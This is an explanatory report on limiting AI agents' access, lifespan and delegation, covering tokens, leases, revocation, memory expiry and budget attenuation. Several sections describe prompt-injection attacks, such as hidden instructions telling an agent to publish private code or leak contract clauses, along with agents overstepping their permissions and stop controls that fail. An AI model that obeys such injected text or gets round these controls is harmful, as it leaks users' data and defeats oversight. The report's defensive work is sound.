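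Auto mode avoids most of the prompts but makes some errors. In Anthropic's tests in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. After a wrongly blocked action, the agent usually needs only one retry. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

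### Fixed scopes

A fixed scope suits the invoice agent because no email or request can widen it. The firm can review the scope once, test it and know what the agent will be able to access tomorrow.

A fixed scope of access works less well for varied tasks, because someone has to anticipate them all. It also tends to widen over time, because each blocked task gives somebody a reason to add a permission, while an unused permission causes no trouble that would lead anyone to remove it.

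*Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and system privileges, and found that the effects on success and expense varied by model. A deployer should therefore test its access limits with the model it plans to use, and again when it changes models.

Limited access can also cause errors that are harder to notice than a failed task. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) examines cases in which access control works correctly but the agent gives an answer that looks complete when important evidence lies outside its permissions. For example, the invoice agent might report that the firm owes a supplier €1,840 because it cannot access a credit note stored in another system. The agent should state which records it searched, so that the reader knows what the answer leaves out.

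### Scopes derived from the request

Software can also work out a new scope for each task from the user's request. In PAuth, the system described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a model turns the request into a short program, and the system uses that program to derive rules that specify each permitted operation and its exact values. If a user asks to pay €50 to one person, the rules permit only that payment. With precisely worded tasks, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate runs and blocked all 634 hostile calls. In another version, 29 tasks left some details open, and PAuth asked the user about them.

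Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to predict permissions from ordinary office requests, with less clear-cut results. The data set had 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company, with 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model denied a necessary permission in 21 per cent of test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a necessary permission in 11 per cent and granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent.

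Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision, the share of granted permissions that are correct, should be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings tested.

The security benefit was nevertheless large. Noyan measured exposure by giving riskier permissions more weight, and compared each design with an agent that holds every permission. Fixed limits for each department reduced exposure by 27.9 per cent, and adding task-by-task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions that the system wrongly removed.

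Requests are a risky basis for permissions because an attacker may be able to influence them. Surapani and colleagues point out that it is circular for the model that needs authorisation to write the policy, since an attacker who manipulates the prompt could then obtain wider authority through the authorisation process itself. Noyan's design avoids this circularity by using a separate model to predict the permissions, but an attacker can still manipulate the request. If an attacker adds "and export the full supplier list" to a task description, the predictor will grant permission for the export. The damage then depends on the department's fixed limit, so permissions based on a request should always stay within a fixed limit.

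Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the user the proposed scope for approval, or using pre-approved templates for common tasks. Asking the user brings back the problem of careless approval, though perhaps in a milder form. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were presumably just bad, but the gap suggests that people give more thought to one substantial decision than to many small ones.

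### Elastic privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it borrow more within an outer limit set by its owner. Each loan expires, and the agent is charged for it by the minute from a budget that refills over time. A separate credential issuer tracks this spending, so the limits hold whatever the model does. The agent can see the charges and choose a method that uses less of its budget, or return access early.

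The cost per minute of all the borrowed access is:

cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over everything borrowed

Here w is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and is higher for a permission requested soon after others, so a burst of requests quickly adds up to a large total.

The factor s rises as the session nears a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price, even if the agent has already given back the access that brought in the other two.

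In an illustrative simulation, an agent has an access budget of 600 units that refills at five units a minute. Once the agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, reading a public project's code uses 1.5 units a minute, and having both read and write access uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. If the agent fixes a failing build by reading for 14 minutes and then adding write access for six, it uses 93 units. Having both kinds of access for all 20 minutes would use 240.

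The simulation also includes an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. The budget cannot cover a ninth, so the owner receives a single request that grows to cover 22 repositories, which looks very odd for an agent summarising comments. By the time the budget runs out, the agent has held eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The rising rate limits how much the agent can read, but the issuer prevents the leak by refusing outright to give it write access to the public project.

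The budget does set a firm limit. Unless the owner adds to it, an agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour, enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour if s and h stayed at 1. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, this limits exposure but not harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and would have used almost none of the budget at a per-minute rate, so irreversible actions should fall under the ban or require approval each time.

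Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices. Agents might ignore them, or leave the task unfinished to save their budget. An attacker could also drain the budget to block legitimate work. The ban can block legitimate work too, because an agent that has read both untrusted text and private code cannot write to a public project for the rest of the session, even when the owner wants it to.

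The proposal directly addresses the gradual growth of permissions. An audit suggests adding access to the baseline if an agent keeps borrowing it and removing baseline access that goes unused, and the owner decides in both cases. Small, reasonable additions could still accumulate, but someone would at least have to look at them.

### When permitted steps combine into harm

Permissions determine what an agent can reach, but they do much less to control what it does there. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a customer database and send email. Each action is harmless alone, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a data leak. Rules on a call's arguments, such as the invoice agent's account check, help with individual calls but miss harm that builds up over several.

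The same thing can happen across agents. A bank may have to keep its advisory staff, who know about pending deals, separate from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data, then delegates a task to a trading agent, information can cross the barrier even though each agent stayed within its own permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. A review that checks permissions one at a time would miss both problems.

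Kaptein and colleagues suggest judging each proposed action in light of everything that came before it. Each of their policies takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

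Suppose a firm rates its data from 0 to 10 for sensitivity, and an agent has read something rated 6. Sending anything outside the firm would then score 0.6. If a second policy scores the same action 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The firm decides at what score to block the action or call in a person. The system can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole history each time. Examples are the highest sensitivity so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the invoice firm's count of unreleased drafts.

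Kaptein and colleagues present a framework without experiments, but one of Noyan's results supports their case for judging actions as they happen. Noyan tried banning risky combinations of permissions before a task began. With the task-by-task prediction switched off, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the exposure in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Many jobs need both permissions in a risky pair without ever using them in a harmful order, and a check made in advance cannot separate these jobs from harmful ones.

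Policies on sequences of actions still depend on someone foreseeing the harmful sequence and labelling the data correctly. If a genuine supplier bills the firm for goods that never arrived, the account is right, the amount matches the order and the agent's steps look normal. The draft payment will go through unless someone has thought to require a delivery note first.

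## How can an agent's lifespan be limited?

The invoice agent's access rules govern each request, but they don't limit how long the agent can keep making requests. To end the agent completely, the firm has to end five things, and different people or programs control them.

| What ends | Who ends it | What survives if only this ends |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The authorisation server, at a set time or earlier | The lease, under which the harness can fetch another token |
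| Lease on the task | Whoever could renew it and doesn't | Tokens still in date, and work that other systems have accepted |
| Process or machine | The operator or the hosting company | Tokens, memory, and scheduled jobs that can start a new process |
| Memory | The deployer, by hand or under a retention rule | Summaries and records that draw on the deleted notes |
| Registered identity | The agent's owner or an administrator | Credentials that nobody entered in the register |

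*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that separates several of these endings. A sleeping agent has its state in storage and no process running. Retiring an agent deletes its working directory and the record of its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. A later step, called collecting, deletes its inbox and its copy of its standing instructions. Its log and work survive both steps, so an investigator can still find out what a retired agent did.

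### Time-to-live

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a permission as a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and a time-to-live, after which the permission stops working. The invoice agent, for example, might be allowed to draft payments in the payment system for ten minutes, provided the account is on file and the amount is within the order's balance. An ordinary token has one expiry time for everything it covers. Under Tallam's definition, the firm could let the agent read the ledger for the whole eight hours but draft payments for only ten minutes at a time.

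Tallam's design deletes expired permissions instead of marking them as expired, so no rule can match one by accident. It also requires every permission to have an end date, and a permission that an agent passes to a sub-agent cannot outlast the original. For longer jobs, a controller renews the permission at intervals and logs each renewal.

The invoice agent's eight-hour lease needs 48 consecutive ten-minute tokens, or 54 if the harness fetches each new token a minute early to avoid gaps. A token issued one minute before the lease ends would remain valid for nine minutes after it, so the authorisation server should make that token expire with the lease.

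### What a stolen token is worth

A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, half of that life remains on average. That is five minutes for a ten-minute token, four hours for an eight-hour token and six months for a key that lasts a year. If the thief needs *t* minutes and the token lasts *T* minutes, the chance that enough time remains is 1 − *t*/*T*.

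Expiry works best against a thief who is slow to find the token, such as someone searching old log files. The ten-minute limit makes almost no difference against an attacker who still has access to the harness, because they can take each new token as it arrives until the lease ends. It also makes little difference if the thief has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens.

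### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an attacker carried out a large theft using stolen credentials that kept working for days. The credentials were tokens belonging to customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies put on their websites and often connect to the customer records they keep in Salesforce. According to The Record, the attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June, and stole the tokens from the cloud systems behind Drift.

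*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attack affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. The chat agent did not misbehave, so the case is evidence about credentials, not about how AI models act.

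Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, three days too late to prevent a data theft from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to the company's timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent the next few days learning how the data was organised. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August.

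Ten-minute tokens might not have stopped that export. A ten-minute token stolen at a random moment would have lasted long enough to complete it about 66 per cent of the time, and a five-minute token about 33 per cent. But the attacker was active at seven times, hours apart, so with ten-minute tokens and no refresh token, the attacker would have had to steal at least seven tokens.

Each week, Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account. If an attacker stole a seven-day credential at a random moment, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of staying valid for the four and a half days this attack lasted. A seven-day limit is much better than no expiry, but an attacker who knew about it could work faster.

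The stolen text also contained 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious activity.

### Leases and renewal

A lease limits an agent only if something can prevent its renewal. If the invoice agent's harness automatically renews the eight-hour lease each time it expires, 1,095 times a year, the agent will never stop, and the firm could still truthfully report that no lease lasts longer than eight hours.

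A lease is weakest when the agent itself can renew it. An agent with an unfinished task will probably ask to continue, and an email can contain a hidden instruction to do so. The lease would then end only if the agent crashed or decided it had finished.

The harness can base renewal on facts the model cannot change, such as whether invoices are left and how many requests the policy check has refused. Zhu and Wang (2026) also note, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, that credentials which depend on a regular signal from a controller limit how long authority can survive the controller's loss. However, outsiders may be able to influence the facts the harness checks. If it renews the lease whenever an invoice is waiting, anyone who sends an invoice every few hours can keep the agent running, so the harness also needs a maximum number of renewals.

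A person who renews an agent's lease can consider whether anyone still needs the agent, which is hard to express as a rule. But people may approve renewals as carelessly as they approve other prompts. One renewal each working day is far less tiring than dozens of prompts in a session, and the person can decide better if the request summarizes what the agent has done since the last one. Work also stops when nobody is available to renew the lease. This hardly matters for an agent that processes invoices, but it could matter a great deal for one that monitors a hospital's computer network overnight.

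The invoice firm can combine the last two methods. The harness fetches new tokens during the day while there is work to do, and an employee starts a new lease each morning.

### Revocation delay

A firm that discovers a problem will want to revoke a token before it expires, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between early revocation and speed. If a service checks tokens without contacting anyone else, revocation is extremely hard or impossible, because the service receives no notice of it. If the service looks up each token's status, it can refuse a revoked one, but every request takes longer. Tokens that last about five minutes are a compromise, because a revoked agent's next attempt to refresh its token will fail.

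Suppose the invoice firm's payment system checks tokens without contacting the issuer, and the firm cancels the agent's lease at 14:03. If the harness fetched a token at 14:02, the payment system will accept it until 14:12.

Noticing the problem often takes much longer. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* covers an August 2026 survey by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence, a security company. In the survey, 32.2 per cent of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while nearly 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. At most of these organisations, a ten-minute token would expire before anyone revoked it, but the harness would have fetched several more by then. The firm therefore needs to revoke both the lease and the current token.

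Software can avoid some of the delay by detecting certain warning signs without waiting for a person. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including leaked credentials, unusual call patterns, poisoned memory, and a change to the agent's model or prompt. The last is easy to overlook, but if the invoice firm replaces the model halfway through a lease, a different agent from the one it tested will finish the day's work.

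### Work that continues after a stop

Even immediate revocation doesn't stop work that other systems have already accepted. Zhu and Wang describe a task that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, but another worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Scheduled jobs and webhooks (automatic calls from one service to another) can also continue or restart work after a session ends.

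The proposed solution has two stages. First, a central record withdraws the authority behind the task, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that refuses any further action relying on that authority, and reports what it had already accepted. Work that another valid authority supports can continue. If a service cannot provide the evidence, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate and doesn't assume that the work has stopped. In a small set of tests, an action scheduled earlier still took effect in the three runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority. Fences blocked the action in the two runs that also used them.

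Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six common software frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably prevented further actions after an operator paused, cancelled or timed out a run. A cancelled tool could still finish its work after the framework reported the cancellation. In five of the frameworks, an agent waiting for approval of one action could carry out another that it had started at the same time.

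When real models ran the agents, such an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened only when the model planned both actions in the same step, which was uncommon. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan built an external gate that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

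*Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that several frameworks and protocols offer. A2A, a protocol that agents use to send each other tasks, lets an operator request cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". The version of CrewAI that *Airlock* examined has time and iteration limits but no command to stop or cancel a run. OpenAI's agent software can cancel some tools while they wait for a result, but not tools that run without such pauses.

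When the invoice firm stops its agent, the main thing left behind is the queue of draft payments. The drafts no longer depend on the agent's token, so an employee could release them the next day. If the firm stops the agent because it suspects fraud, it should freeze the drafts as well.

### Stored memory

An agent can run for only a few minutes a day and still be affected by something it read months ago. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines always-on agents by the state they store, whether or not they run continuously. This state includes memories, unfinished commitments, permissions and the conditions that start new work. In the 435 works the paper reviews, researchers focused more on storing and retrieving this state than on controlling or deleting it.

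Suppose a fraudulent email leads the invoice agent to save a note that one supplier's price differences are always acceptable. The token and the lease expire by evening, but the note remains. The next morning, a new session with a valid token reads the note and stops reporting overcharges from that supplier. Checking new emails for hidden instructions would not help, because the instruction is already in the agent's memory.

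An agent's old notes can cause problems even without an attacker. Ding and colleagues give the example of a months-old summary that overrides newer evidence because the search system ranks it higher. Deleting a bad note may not remove every trace of it, since the agent may have copied it into a summary or turned it into a routine it now follows.

Each saved item therefore needs its own expiry date and a record of its source. The invoice firm could delete notes when each batch is finished, except those an employee has chosen to keep. If the firm also recorded which summaries draw on each note, it could find and delete those summaries too. The agent would lose some useful knowledge. For example, if a supplier always sends goods in two deliveries, the agent would raise the same query every month until somebody approved a note about it.

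### Agents without owners

An agent's registered identity can last for years, so someone has to be responsible for ending it. Few organisations seem to do this well. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they fully retired them. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers. It was commissioned by Token Security, which sells products for managing such identities.

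*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures that the security company Arrakis collected from its customers. About 76 per cent of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run for 180 days, yet they kept their credentials. Someone outside the customer's company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, and 19 per cent used keys or tokens that never expire. Arrakis's customers may not be typical, but the figures come from working systems rather than from people's own judgments of how well they manage their agents.

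Many of these agents were probably experiments. Organisations in the Enterprise Management Associates survey had indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 30 per cent of their agent pilots, often without removing the agents' access.

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Retirement ends the agent's authority but keeps its record for auditors. If the employee responsible for the invoice agent resigns, the firm's staff directory can trigger an automatic suspension, which lasts until a new owner takes on the agent or an administrator retires it. Retiring the agent immediately might disrupt work that other people depend on, while doing nothing would leave it active with no one responsible for it.

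If an agent's owner dies, a firm can appoint somebody else. Replacing the owner is much harder on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator can switch off. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that earn money on a blockchain and pay for their own computing. When the owner of such an agent dies, no key expires and the agent keeps running. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can revive it later by sending more. Basic versions of these agents already exist. Since 2024, a project called Spore.fun has run agents that have their own wallets and launch digital tokens to pay their costs.

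Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. Criminals could register a living owner as dead to take over that owner's agents. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks for it, then name a person it invented as heir. The standard is a design exercise, not a forecast, but it shows that an ownership rule can work only if some service is able to refuse an agent that has no real owner. The invoice firm's authorisation server can do this, but a blockchain is designed to prevent anyone from refusing an agent.

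### Costs of short lifespans

ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* covers a 2026 SANS Institute survey in which 92 per cent of organisations did not replace their machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. SANS attributes this largely to fear that a change will break services.

The fear that expiry will cause outages has some basis. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator who blamed a major outage on an agent using an expired credential. Nobody noticed until systems failed, and the company had almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. The quotation comes from a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, in which 40 per cent of developers reported giving agents access that remained active after the task ended. Regular, automatic expiry might have exposed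 the fault earlier, because a harness that must renew its token every ten minutes will fail soon after a setup mistake, while the same mistake can go unnoticed for months with a yearly key.

Interruptions can also cause an agent to repeat work. If the invoice agent's process ends after the payment system stores a draft but before the harness records the reference number, the agent may create the draft again when it resumes. The policy check will catch the duplicate only if it counts unreleased drafts. Khan found a related fault in the LangGraph framework, where an action completed before a pause ran again after the agent resumed. Eisenach and colleagues' system records each planned action before starting it, but they acknowledge that a crash can still leave the outcome uncertain. The usual remedy is to give each draft a unique identifier, so that the payment system recognises a repeated request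 and returns the original draft.

The agent also loses context when a session ends. If it was halfway through a dispute over a delivery, the new session has to reread the correspondence or rely on a saved summary, which may omit important details. The harness can reduce this loss by starting no new invoices in the last few minutes of a lease and letting the agent finish the current one. Longer jobs need saved notes, which reintroduce the problems of stored memory.

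Short-lived tokens also make it harder to trace what an agent did. One day's work by the invoice agent appears in the payment system's log under at least 48 different tokens. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 46 per cent of respondents already could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Surapani and colleagues favour combining short-lived authority with a permanent identity record. If every token carries the agent's permanent identifier and the lease number, an investigator can find the whole day's actions with one search.

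## What authority may an agent pass to the sub-agents it creates?

The invoice agent may start up to three sub-agents, and each needs some authority to do its work. The agent could most easily provide it by sharing its own token. Each sub-agent could then read the whole mailbox and draft any payment the agent could, and an attacker who hid an instruction in an email would have four agents to deceive instead of one.

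Attenuation avoids this by narrowing authority each time one party delegates it to another. For agents, the rule has four conditions:

```
permissions of the child     ⊆  permissions of the parent
expiry of the child          ≤  expiry of the parent
depth of the child           <  depth of the parent
all the children's budgets,
added together               ≤  what the parent has left
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of". Depth is the number of further levels of delegation an agent may create, and a budget can cover anything the agent uses up, such as money or requests. Suppose the invoice agent gives one sub-agent the paper merchant's invoices at 10:00:

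| | Invoice agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the mailbox, read the ledger, draft payments | Read the merchant's ledger records, draft payments to the merchant |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 10:10 |
| Depth | 1 | 0 |
| Budget for drafts | €12,000 | €4,000 |

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the rule to an agent that summarises a confidential contract and leaves the formatting to a worker. The worker may send its output only to the user. The contract contains hidden instructions for the worker to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address, but a monitor outside the model blocks this because the address is not among the worker's permitted destinations. The monitor would also block the creation of a worker whose permitted destinations included that address. In tests on 45 attacks, one open model attempted the attacker's intended action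 42 times and another 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt.

Attenuation cannot prevent every leak, however well it is engineered. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a task legitimately sends material somewhere an outsider can see, a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of that material cannot prevent a leak by that route. The attenuation rule stops authority from growing, but it lets a child hold exactly the same permissions as its parent, provided the child's depth is smaller, so someone still has to decide what the sub-agent needs.

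Narrowing the permissions passed to sub-agents does not stop them from combining permitted steps into a leak, such as when one reads a database and another sends an email. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore passes down a list of forbidden combinations along with the permissions. Each delegation can add to the list but not remove anything, and the system compares every request with what the session has already done. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, so the result did not depend on whether the attack worked on a model. The rate of data theft on the AgentDojo tests fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell substantially, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

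### Budgets need a shared count

Suppose the invoice agent may draft €15,000 of payments a day and has already drafted €3,000, leaving €12,000. It starts three sub-agents and gives each a budget of €12,000. If each budget is checked separately against the €12,000 remaining, all three pass. The sub-agents can now draft €36,000 between them. If the agent also keeps its own allowance, the total is €48,000, four times what it had left.

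Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never increases from one link of a delegation chain to the next. The proof requires each child to inherit its parent's spending so far, since otherwise a parent could use up its allowance and start a child with a fresh one. But the theorem compares each agent only with its own parent. In the example, if all three sub-agents inherited the €3,000 already spent under the €15,000 ceiling, each would have €12,000 left, as the theorem requires, but together they could still draft €36,000.

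One remedy is to divide the money in advance, with €4,000 for each sub-agent and nothing for the parent. The sub-agents can then work without consulting anyone, but one may be unable to process a €5,000 invoice while another has €3,500 it will never use. Software outside the agent also has to record the division, or a deceived agent could promise €4,000 to each of six sub-agents. The alternative is a single running total for the whole group, which lets any sub-agent use whatever money remains but requires every draft to pass through one counter. The invoice firm's policy check already needs such a count for unreleased drafts, so a running total is the easier choice.

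A service can check permissions, expiry and depth by looking only at the chain of grants behind a request, but to check the budget it also needs information about the sub-agent's siblings. Some methods of enforcing attenuation don't provide that information, which matters when choosing between them.

### Asking a server for a narrower token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to swap one token for another. For a sub-agent, the exchange could work as follows:

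1. The invoice agent's harness sends the authorisation server two tokens. One represents the party whose authority is in use, here the invoice agent, and the other identifies the sub-agent that will act.
2. It also specifies the access it wants, such as reading the ledger, and the service where the sub-agent will use it.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token.
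4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the ledger.

The new token can contain a field called "act", which identifies the party now acting. If the sub-agent delegates again, the server can nest the old "act" field inside a new one, so the token lists every party in the chain. Another field, "may_act", identifies a party permitted to act for the token's subject. The server can check this field for the sub-agent's name before it allows the exchange.

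The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. In one of its examples, a client exchanges a token with three scopes for one with the same three scopes that expires 50 minutes later than the original, which breaks the expiry condition. The server's policy determines what the new token allows and when it expires, so a firm that wants attenuation has to write it into that policy.

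A record of the chain, which is kept for investigators, also doesn't narrow a sub-agent's authority. A token might list the invoice agent and two sub-agents below it, while its scope still covers everything the invoice agent could do. Under the standard, services deciding on access are to ignore every listed party except the current one.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that OAuth 2.0 token exchange keeps no record of the original authorisation chain, but this overlooks the nested "act" fields. Muruaga more accurately says that the standard can record a chain but does not calculate a reduction in authority at each step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard also does not define how to preserve and validate the chain over several exchanges. A June 2026 draft by Prasad and colleagues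 offers six ways to do so.

### Narrowing a token without a server

Some tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a chain of codes. The issuing service computes the first code from an identifier and a secret key. To add a restriction such as "supplier = paper merchant", the holder computes a new code from the old one and the text of the restriction, then passes on the new code without the old one. The calculation cannot be reversed, so a sub-agent cannot recover the old code and drop the restriction. To check the token, the service repeats the whole calculation from its secret key and compares the result with the code it received.

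Any service that can check a macaroon must have the secret key, and could therefore forge one. This hardly matters if the payment system issues and checks its own macaroons, but it is a serious drawback when several companies have to check the same macaroon.

Biscuits solve that problem with public-key signatures. The token is a series of signed blocks, and each holder can add a block of restrictions at the end. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the series but cannot use that key to create a new token. The service applies the conditions in every block, so an added block can narrow what earlier blocks allowed but cannot widen it.

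Both formats let an agent narrow its token before passing it on, but neither requires it to. If a hidden instruction causes the agent to hand over its token unchanged, the receiver gets all of the agent's authority. The harness should therefore create the sub-agent's token by a fixed rule.

According to South, token exchange keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but each exchange takes time. Offline narrowing is faster and suits networks with no common server. However, South calls revocation down a chain of such tokens a largely unsolved problem, and suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows. The service has to keep a single count for all the tokens derived from one original. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of 20 operations can start three sub-agents with 20 each.

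### A worked case: the Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuits for delegation between agents. In one example, a person asks an agent to research a topic. The person's system creates a first block that allows searching and email, caps spending at 500 cents, limits delegation to a depth of three (the protocol's default), and expires after 30 minutes.

The agent passes the research to a specialist by adding a second block to the token. This block allows only searching, lowers the spending ceiling to 100 cents and states the reason as "research query: climate policy trends". The specialist sends the whole token to a search service, which checks the signatures, permissions, depth and expiry time before it answers. Afterwards, the specialist can add a final block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. Because the specialist reports this information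 itself, the block shows who made the claim but doesn't prove it is true.

Every delegation must include a reason, and a service rejects the token if the reason field is empty. The recorded reason helps an investigator, though a deceived agent can write anything in that field.

The checks add very little delay. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a delegation that took about 2.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the model. AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in six kinds of attack. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a reason. They have no fields for either, so the comparison favoured AIP. All the attacks broke rules that AIP checks explicitly, so the perfect score is evidence that the software follows its specification. AIP's checks would not stop an agent from misusing a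 tool it has permission to use.

AIP does not enforce the budget condition. The 100 cents is a ceiling written in one token, and the services that check the token do not add up what its holder spends. The agent in the example could give 100 cents to each of ten specialists, for a total of 1,000 cents despite a ceiling of 500. Prakash leaves such totals to the software that runs the agents.

| Limit on the child | Tran-Truong and colleagues | Token exchange | AIP |
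|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Within the parent's | The server decides | Within the parent's |
| Expiry | Not in the prototype | The server decides | No later than the parent's |
| Depth | Smaller than the parent's | No rule | At most three by default |
| Siblings' total budget | No rule | No rule | Left to other software |
| Number of siblings | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### How many sub-agents can there be?

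If each agent may start three others and delegation stops after three levels, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. In general, with *b* children each and *d* levels, the total is:

agents = 1 + b + b² + … + b<sup>d</sup>

Small increases in the number of children or levels can add many agents. With four children each instead of three, the total rises from 40 to 85. With three children each and a fourth level, it rises to 121. With ten children each and three levels, it is 1,111. AIP's default depth does not cap the total, because one agent can have any number of children. If each of the 40 agents in the first example holds the €12,000 budget that passed the separate checks, together they can draft €480,000.

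A deployer who sets breadth and depth limits separately may not notice how many agents they allow in total, so it is safer to cap the total as well. For example, an agent with permission for 12 descendants could start three children and give each permission for three more, which uses 3 + 9 = 12. As with a spending limit, software that monitors the whole family has to keep the count, because a service that monitors only one branch cannot count the agents in the others.

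The deployer also has to say whether the cap applies to agents running at one time or to all those ever started. The invoice agent may have three sub-agents running at a time. If each finishes in ten minutes and the agent replaces it immediately, it starts 144 in an eight-hour lease without exceeding the cap. That may not slow the ledger, but each new sub-agent also reads more invoices and could receive a new budget. A second limit of perhaps 30 sub-agents per lease would reveal an agent stuck in a loop.

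### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping the invoice agent does not necessarily stop its sub-agents, which may be running with valid tokens of their own or still waiting in a queue.

The expiry condition limits how long such orphans can last, but that can still be a long time. Suppose the invoice agent and its sub-agent both hold leases that run until 17:00. If an operator stops the agent at 9:10, the sub-agent can continue for another 7 hours and 50 minutes. If sub-agents instead hold ten-minute leases that only their parent can renew, they all stop by 9:20. Any grandchildren also stop by then, because their leases cannot end later than their parents'. The drawback is that when the agent crashes for a harmless reason, its sub-agents' unfinished work stops too.

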